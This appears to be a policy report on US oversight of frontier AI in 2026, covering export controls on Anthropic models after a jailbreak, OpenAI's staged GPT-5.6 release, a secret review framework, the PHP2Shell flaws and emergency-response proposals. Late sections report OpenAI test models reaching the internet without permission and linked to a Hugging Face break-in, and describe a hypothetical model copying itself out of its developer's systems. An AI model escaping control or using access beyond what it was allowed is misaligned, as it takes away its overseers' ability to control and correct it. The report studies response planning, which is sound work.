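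The research behind the complaint came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of it and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

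Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a different account. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Stamos, who works for an AI security company, had less reason to defend Anthropic. The government has not published its evaluation, so the public evidence supports Anthropic's assessment, though officials may have known something they could not disclose.

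On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained offline, although it had more safeguards. A short list of known organisations is much easier to monitor than the public, which could explain the difference.

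Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

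Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that, by Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why Fable had to go offline while Anthropic improved them. By contrast, when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI simply repaired them.

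### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a separate regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

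*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the legal basis for Lutnick's ban doubtful. The military intelligence regulation applies to a defined set of countries, but the ban would have covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Chinese officer. A more basic problem is that export law controls the release of technology to foreigners. Giving someone the model weights would probably count as a release, but someone who uses Fable receives only answers, not the weights or the code.

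Commerce itself had taken a similar view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

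The department could argue that distillation makes access a slow way of transferring the technology. The Harvard essay's counterargument is an analogy with ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write, but exclude object code, which computers run, even though skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code.

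The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that some individual answers might be controlled technology. This theory avoids the problem of access, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

On 18 June, members of Congress questioned this use of export law in a letter to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after that, which gave the courts less reason to rule on them. The government may therefore use export controls this way again, and developers have to plan for that.

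### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. It was only a request, and the officials are not known to have cited any law that would have let them require it. The process Trump had ordered on 2 June was not due until August.

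OpenAI started the preview on 26 June with about 20 unnamed customers. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). After the administration approved a broad release, the company opened the model to the public on 9 July.

OpenAI objected to the process in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) but went along with it. It said this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because it would keep the best tools from users, businesses, cybersecurity defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to a "short-term step" because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

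In its own testing, OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, or the equivalent, to search for universal jailbreaks. A single chip would need about 80 years to do this. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the flagship model, Sol, found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI still acknowledged that tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

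The White House said it was continuing to collaborate with developers on the challenges of a fast-growing technology. After the launch, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI addressed them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, saw the arrangement as appointees deciding company by company who gets the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." These accounts are compatible, since officials can cooperate with developers without having a written standard.

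The government's role then grew. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC reported in July that companies needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The June order had described choosing partners as a joint task. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

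### How long the restrictions lasted

| Model | What happened | Who imposed it | Legal basis | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Partners only | Anthropic | None needed | 63 days, from 7 April until the public got Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards |
| Fable 5 | Offline for everyone | Anthropic, to comply with Commerce's letter | Export law | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July |
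| Mythos 5 | Offline, then back for approved American organisations | Anthropic, to comply with Commerce's letter | Export law | 14 days for approved organisations; at least 19 for others |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved customers | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None cited | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July |

The 13-day figure for GPT-5.6 assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have opened it to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI might have staged the launch anyway, or launched earlier, so the government may have caused a shorter or longer delay. Sources differ on the end date for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July for both models, but Quartz reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations could use Mythos 5. Both may be right, because Mythos 5 had never been on general sale.

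The longest restriction was the one Anthropic chose for itself, but holding back a new product is much easier than withdrawing one that customers have already built into their own software. Fable's shutdown also affected only one developer, while its rivals kept selling their best existing models. As in the earlier example of two rival companies, a delay imposed on one developer alone harms it much more than a rule for all of them would.

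### A framework that few people have read

Agencies met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials showed it to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

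高 (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*) that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so it was unclear how final the framework was. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary led the work together.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. Trump's advisers told companies that the exemption would apply for now. This is a large gap in principle, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after release the way Anthropic withdrew Fable, so a review can prevent harm only if it happens before release. In practice, the exemption may matter less while the best open models trail the best closed ones. Many of the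 strongest open models also come from China, where Washington can't require a review.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

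At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point plan promises independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitment is "morally binding", which means it has no more legal force than the promises of 2023.

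The government has not published which models it has reviewed since July, or the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether later releases such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 went through the framework, or how long any review took. More is known about access to the riskiest abilities. In October Anthropic expanded the programme through which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer filters. The programme now has three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing moved into one called Specialized Access. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether officials still had to approve who was given access.

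### British testers and the independence of CAISSI

Also in September, the US government asked developers not to give British testers new models until it had tested them. The two countries' institutes had tested models together in 2024, and UK AISI had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before its launch. Testing first could help American officials prevent leaks and deal with dangerous findings before more people learned of them. But if the launch date is fixed and American tests take most of the time before it, British testers may have only a few days left, and they have no legal right to more.

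CAISI, which changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has an annual budget of $10 million. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The same report, from 8 November, describes some disorder at CAISSI. Officials hired a new director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

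Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Officials might also exaggerate a finding to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued.

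There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. But Kessler cited the centre's work to justify restricting Fable, and Anthropic cited it as proof that the same model's safeguards were excellent. Neither side published the results. If CAISSI published even short summaries, readers could check such claims.

The government might also acquire a financial interest in its release decisions. Trump has suggested that it own part of the leading AI companies, and Altman confirmed in July, as GPT-5.6 went on general release, that talks about a stake were continuing. An owner would profit when its company launched a model and might also profit when a rival's launch was delayed.

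### Whether companies could refuse

The process in the June order is legally voluntary, with no penalty for staying out, and the White House never ordered OpenAI to do anything. The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic had limited Mythos before any official asked, and it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. OpenAI wanted to be able to show that its safety claims were sound, and Altman said the world would otherwise "get uncomfortable very fast".

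However, OpenAI received its request while Fable, the best public model from its main rival, Anthropic, was offline because of a government letter. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose 13 days of general sales by agreeing, and thought that refusing might bring an order like Anthropic's. If that order also lasted 19 days and each lost day cost the same, refusing would be the better choice only if the chance of an order was below 13 in 19, or about 68%. But nobody knew on 24 June how long Fable would be offline. If OpenAI expected a 60-day shutdown, the threshold would fall to 22%, so it could think an order unlikely and still decide to agree.

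Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the result a "soft compliance system" and thinks companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. That seems right for the strongest closed models, but no developer is publicly known to have refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. A company probably does have a real choice when officials consider its model harmless, though the process matters least in that case.

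### The case for secrecy and speed

If developers knew exactly how the NSA tested a model, they could train it to score just below the threshold. The tests might also include unpatched software vulnerabilities, and publishing those would help attackers. A foreign intelligence service could infer from the threshold alone which attacks the United States expects to be able to stop.

Speed matters because a jailbreak can spread within hours. If the Fable jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, each day of discussion would have given criminals and foreign states another day to use it. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Congress would have taken far longer to pass a law. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce used the tools it had, and that it could later write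 narrower rules by publishing technical limits that apply to every developer.

These are good reasons for secret test questions and quick temporary restrictions. They don't justify withholding from the public how long a review may last, how a company can challenge a decision, or what makes an organisation a trusted partner, because an attacker would learn very little from those details.

### Unknown rules, large firms and a single judge

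A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell early in training whether its model is likely to cross it, and may find out only weeks before launch, when changes are expensive. The order lets agencies decide whether to share their assessments with developers. In August, five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear rules instead of shifting, improvised instructions. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the process with federal decisions about drugs and vehicle safety, which involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

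The coalition that wrote to the White House in September argues that secrecy also helps the biggest companies, because they have seen the framework and most smaller developers have not. Large firms can also send engineers to Washington for weeks. This advantage is real but limited, because small companies are unlikely to train a model that crosses the threshold, and the exemption for open models covers many of the others. The government's June restrictions applied to two of the largest developers.

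The choice of trusted partners may affect more companies. A bank with early access to a model that is good at finding security flaws can repair its systems before criminals get a similar model. If nobody knows how to qualify, the places may go to organisations that officials already know. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help with cyber tools, but they are the least likely to have contacts in Washington.

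Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order is slightly ambiguous on this point. Several agencies develop the tests and the threshold together, and the director then makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a model, or both. Liu reads it as both, but on any reading the director has the decisive role and no outsider checks the result.

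Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. Separately, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a water company, for example, could see whether it qualified and apply.

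The published criteria would be easier to adopt than the outside assessors, because they reveal nothing about the tests. Using assessors would add time, which Liu considers manageable because the centres already work under contract for the Defense Department. But those contracts limit the centres' independence. The NSA belongs to the same department, so a centre that contradicted the NSA's director would be disagreeing with part of its main customer. The centres could still catch technical mistakes, but they would be a weaker check on political pressure, especially if their findings were as secret as the NSA's.

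## Public defences and emergency response (2025 to 2026)

When a trusted partner uses a frontier model to find a software flaw, someone still has to fix it, and everyone who runs the software has to install the fix. The model's developer controls neither step. It also can't treat patients in an outbreak or switch off another company's computers. Software maintainers, hospitals, utilities and governments have to do this work.

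### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409, which set up the federal release framework, also told the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The order, as published in the Federal Register, makes participation voluntary for AI companies and operators of essential services. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, but The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating by then.

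Gold Eagle is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, rank them, and coordinate the writing and distribution of patches. Suppose a program's maintainers have 600 reports waiting and can check 100 a month. If they work in order of arrival, a dangerous flaw will wait three months on average. If someone first removes 200 duplicates and 250 false reports, the maintainers can check the remaining 150 in six weeks, starting with the most dangerous.

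This would help most with open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free and volunteers often maintain. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles security reports for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that someone on the team reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict.

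The Treasury Department houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The administration did not name the open-source groups and infrastructure companies taking part. It also did not say which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). SC Media also reported that Anthropic was likely to take part. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them.

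That could change for banks. A law firm's blog post, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), suggested that regulators might later mention the clearinghouse in their guidance on how banks should handle software flaws. Banks would then find it harder to stay out, even though the scheme is voluntary.

At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws and coordinating checks on them. It gave no figures, and no results from the months since are publicly known. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right, because the programme relies on agencies' existing powers and money.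 It can rank the reports better, but the same few maintainers still have to deal with them.

### How the PHP flaws were found and repaired

In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. PHP limits how much memory each request can use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that reached this limit at the wrong moment could make PHP leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. On at least one common type of server, the attack worked before any of the website's own code ran, so web developers could not have blocked it in their code.

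*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports a different explanation from the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language. The foundation said that work on one of the flaws had stalled for months and that the maintainers could not agree on a fix.

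In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to turn bugs into working attacks. A clearinghouse ranking those bugs in 2024 might well have put them near the bottom, and that ranking would have been wrong by 2026. Clearinghouses therefore need to revise their rankings regularly, because a flaw that no one can exploit today may be easy for next year's models to exploit.

Calif reported its findings to the foundation privately. Over the following months, the biggest web hosts received fixes before the public so they could protect as many sites as possible before attackers learned of the flaws. The participants had agreed to keep the flaws secret until 22 October, but on 20 October screenshots of an anonymous post and of Calif's attack tool spread online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws. PHP released the patches a day early (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors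 got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*).

One supplier, Chainguard, had shipped the fixes to its own customers before the agreed date. This protected those customers but put others at risk, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old version. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up to scrutiny. Amazon did record an attempted attack four days before the public release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That supports the general worry that waiting is risky, but it doesn't show that Chainguard's information was right.

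### What governments and site owners did

On 21 October, CISA urged everyone to install the PHP patches and said it had not yet seen any attacks, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026). On 26 October, it added the flaws to its list of those under active exploitation and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to install the patches, but it could only advise everyone else. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to describe the attacks and that its definition of active exploitation includes failed attempts. In Europe, governments began taking servers offline, according to *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026).

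The government created Gold Eagle to handle problems like this one, in which researchers used AI to exploit a flaw in widely used open-source software. Gold Eagle is not publicly known to have played any part, though it may have helped in private.

CISA already has ways to warn the organisations that run essential services, but the White House left it out of a newer AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the task force could struggle to work with those organisations without CISA.

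Site owners had the most confusing job. Many spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had installed properly. The leaked messages were right about how serious the flaws were, but they added to the confusion by getting most of the details wrong and recommending a settings change that was not the real stopgap. In November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so even owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again.

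The feared wave of attacks did not appear to have happened by 27 October, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers. Two large security companies had reported successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims.

Whittaker credits the private repairs, but also the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. It is hard to tell how much each contributed. Outside experts worked out how to attack the servers within days, and many more would have been vulnerable by then if large hosts had not patched early. The quiet therefore does not show that people overreacted. But a flaw that was easier to exploit could have caused far more damage in the same few days, and many servers still lacked the patch at the end of October.

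The shortage of money is easier to fix than the difficulty of reaching every site owner. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that the foundation had one full-time staff member. Bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. Each company that relies on PHP has an incentive to let someone else pay, so maintaining PHP is a good candidate for public funding. The June order, however, asked officials to look for existing grant money for AI that detects flaws. Better detection will lengthen the queue of unrepaired flaws unless there are more people to write repairs.

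### Outbreaks and emergencies that cross sectors

If a model's filters failed and someone built a biological weapon, hospitals and public laboratories would see the first cases. If ten people have a new disease and the number of cases doubles every four days, there will be 640 cases after 24 days and 5,120 after 36. Health officials who notice the outbreak on day 24 instead of day 36 have an eighth as many cases to deal with, whether or not AI contributed to the outbreak.

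A developer might hold evidence that could help doctors identify the disease sooner, such as a banned user's questions about a particular virus. But the health agency would have to know which company to ask, and someone at the company would have to know that the request was urgent.

Other fields make some of these arrangements in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must pass on warnings of dangerous outbreaks within set times. In the United States, a designated federal agency leads on each essential sector, such as energy, and keeps permanent contact with the companies in it. The nuclear industry has a standard scale for accidents, so people in different countries can quickly understand how serious one is. Mengesha recommends all three as models for AI, though he notes that countries still lack the capacity to do everything they promised under the health rules.

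An AI emergency may involve more than one sector. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a cyberattack spreads until it compromises a biology laboratory's safety procedures. A computer security agency and a health agency would each be responsible for part of the response, and each might wait for the other to act. A joint exercise could reveal this problem, but Qiao and colleagues found such exercises rare in the 24 countries they studied.

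### A registry of emergency plans

Although Mengesha criticises company policies for neglecting joint response, he thinks prevention is the best use of money against the worst risks. But even very reliable prevention will eventually fail. If each of 100 independent attempts to cause harm has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses about rivals look a little like the plans he wants, because they set out a response in advance. But that response is to weaken the company's own protections, which doesn't help anyone deal with an attack.

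Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of "if-then" plans. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, utilities and government agencies would each file a plan stating what event would make them act, what they would do, and what staff and money they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

In one of his scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, so no one knows how dangerous it is. The following invented plans show what the authority might find.

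| Who files the plan | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It finds signs that a model has copied itself elsewhere | It alerts the agency and cloud companies within an hour and tells them what to search for |
| Cloud company | The agency declares an emergency | It searches its machines, suspends any account running the model and saves the evidence |
| Government agency | A cloud company confirms that it has found the model | It declares an emergency and warns utilities |
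| Electricity company | The agency sends a warning | It cuts remote access to its control systems and runs them by hand for up to two days |

Each plan is sensible on its own, but they fail together because the cloud company won't search until the agency declares an emergency, and the agency won't declare one until the cloud company has found the model. As a result, the electricity company never gets a warning. A reviewer could find this deadlock in an afternoon, and the cloud company could fix it by agreeing to search as soon as the developer raises the alarm.

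### Cost, secrecy and plans nobody follows

The basic version would need fairly few resources. Mengesha thinks it requires only a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them, and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency. If 50 organisations each spent two weeks of staff time on each of ten scenarios, the total would be about 20 person-years. A frontier developer could easily spare its share of 20 staff weeks. A rural water company might struggle to do so, and could reasonably be asked to plan only for the few scenarios that affect it most.

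Keeping the plans useful would cost more. The people watching for warning signs need steady funding, or they will check only occasionally. If they raise too many false alarms, others will stop believing them.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because companies and governments don't want rivals to know what their models can do or where they are vulnerable. Mengesha would make the scenarios widely available but restrict the plans to organisations that need them. He considers a worldwide registry unrealistic for now and suggests starting within one country, one industry or a pair of allies.

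Restricted access to the plans would often be enough. An electricity company needs to know that a cloud company will suspend a dangerous account, but not how the cloud company finds the account. Still, the authority would hold a large collection of emergency plans, and an attacker who stole them could learn how to trigger a needless shutdown. It might be safer for each organisation to keep its full plan and give the authority only the parts that others depend on.

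The hardest objection is that organisations may file impressive plans and then ignore them. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts, public computing resources or lighter regulation. Organisations could also put up money that they would lose if a trigger they had chosen occurred and they failed to act. But this would give them a reason to choose vague or unlikely triggers, much as SB 53 rewards a developer for promising less. Reviewers would have to mark such plans down enough to cancel that advantage.

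Mengesha acknowledges that some organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. This is true if participants treat the plans as drafts to practise and improve. But the registry could make things worse if a utility neglects its own preparations because it trusts a plan that a cloud company will not follow. Unannounced drills would be a good way to test the plans. For example, an official could call the cloud company's emergency number on a Sunday night to see whether anyone who can suspend an account answers.

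### When a model escapes its operator's control

Researchers have begun to work out how to respond to an escape, including Somani, Friedman and colleagues in *Strengthening emergency preparedness and response for AI loss of control incidents* (2025), written for RAND Europe, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues in *The loss of control playbook* (2025). Mengesha credits both with developing practical frameworks for an emergency, but says neither deals with how organisations can credibly coordinate their responses in advance. His registry is meant to fill that gap.

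The break-in at Hugging Face was a small example of that gap, since OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own models. If there had been a single place to report attacks by unidentified AIs, officials there could have asked every developer to search its recent tests. That might have shortened the delay considerably if each developer kept good enough records and had agreed to search them quickly.

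A written trigger could also have helped OpenAI earlier. Its staff knew before the break-in that models were reaching the internet without permission, but testing continued. If OpenAI had decided in advance to stop any test in which this happened, the staff on call would not have had to judge how dangerous the behaviour was. They would still have had to recognise it, which the leaders handling the July server outage failed to do.

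An escape would be harder to handle if the model spread to machines rented from another company, because its developer could not switch it off there. The cloud company would have to identify the machines and have a contractual or legal right to suspend them, preferably without cutting off other customers on the same system, such as a hospital. If the machines were abroad, a government would need help from another government. These are mostly questions of authority, which a developer can't settle by making a safer model.

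### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or withdraw the copies, so governments and software maintainers have to protect possible targets.

The developer can still reduce the danger before release. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so the new one is still far better at hacking.

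Unlike a filter, this kind of protection is part of the weights, so a user can't turn it off. But a skilled user can train the model on the missing material. Much of hacking is reading code and noticing mistakes, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at ordinary programming. That may explain why the score fell so little.

Moonshot released the model on 23 October and its weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During those 12 days, the company could still monitor customers and withdraw the model. By comparison, the PHP project and the large web hosts had months to prepare for two flaws. If an open model could find many such flaws, attackers could start looking for them the day its weights came out, so maintainers would need access to the model well before then.

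The developer of an open model must carry out almost all of its duties before publication. It can test what the model does after someone trains away its refusals, remove dangerous material, give defenders early access, and keep the weights private if the danger is too great. After publication, government testers can examine the model without the developer's permission, and cloud companies can watch for misuse by customers who run it on their machines, but nobody can monitor an attacker who runs it on their own computers.

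Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack on its systems, and volunteers who maintain free software can run an open model without applying to a company for access. An American ban on open models would take this option away from them without stopping developers in China.

The time available for public defences depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. If the gap is six months, software maintainers have about that long to find and fix the flaws that only a closed model can find today, and the people who run the software have to install the fixes within the same period.

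## Proposals for who should test, decide and stop (June to December 2026)

In June 2026 federal officials held up two companies' models without a published standard for doing so, and the three state laws gave no one the power to stop a release. Between June and August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) each proposed a national system. All four want developers to publish safety plans and outsiders to check them. They disagree most about whether anyone but the developer should decide on a release.

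### Four plans

OpenAI published the earliest proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the provisions shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law. Once CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has enough skilled staff, the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

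OpenAI launches models often, so it has a commercial interest in a test that can't delay a launch for long. It also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognised evaluation. That would favour companies already working with CAISI, including OpenAI.

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. Developers would test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it. A government agency could act in four situations:

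- a required report or evaluation is missing
- the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

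Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that has the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The framework is less definite, presenting the blocking power as a set of options and leaving room for policymakers to start with something lighter. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and invites outside reviews, so these rules would probably burden it less than a rival that does neither.

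Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published on 25 June, proposes a private regulator that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise, much like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Its board would include both industry representatives and independent directors. Before a major release, a developer would attest to this body that it had followed its own safety plan and applied suitable standards. Outside auditors would check once a year, although Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary". The developer could respond to the auditors' findings before they finished their report, which would stay confidential.

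In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that developers at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, SiliconANGLE reports. Google's paper does not include this requirement, so the company and the head of its AI laboratory differ on who could stop a model.

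ARI does not sell AI models, but it is an advocacy group that campaigns for regulation. Its August plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, gives government the largest role. A federal regulator would write minimum standards for safety plans and could never reduce the level of protection they provide. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. Accredited private verifiers might later take over much of the work of checking that developers follow their plans, but they could never take over judging whether the plans are good enough. Senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release for 72 hours, and would then need a court's help to extend the halt. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

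| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those with the most capable models; no figure | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Above 10²⁶ operations at first, then a test of abilities | Above 10²⁶ operations, plus $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Who writes the standard | Congress, with CAISI developing the tests | Developers write their plans; an agency may set rules for evaluators | The industry-funded regulator | A federal regulator |
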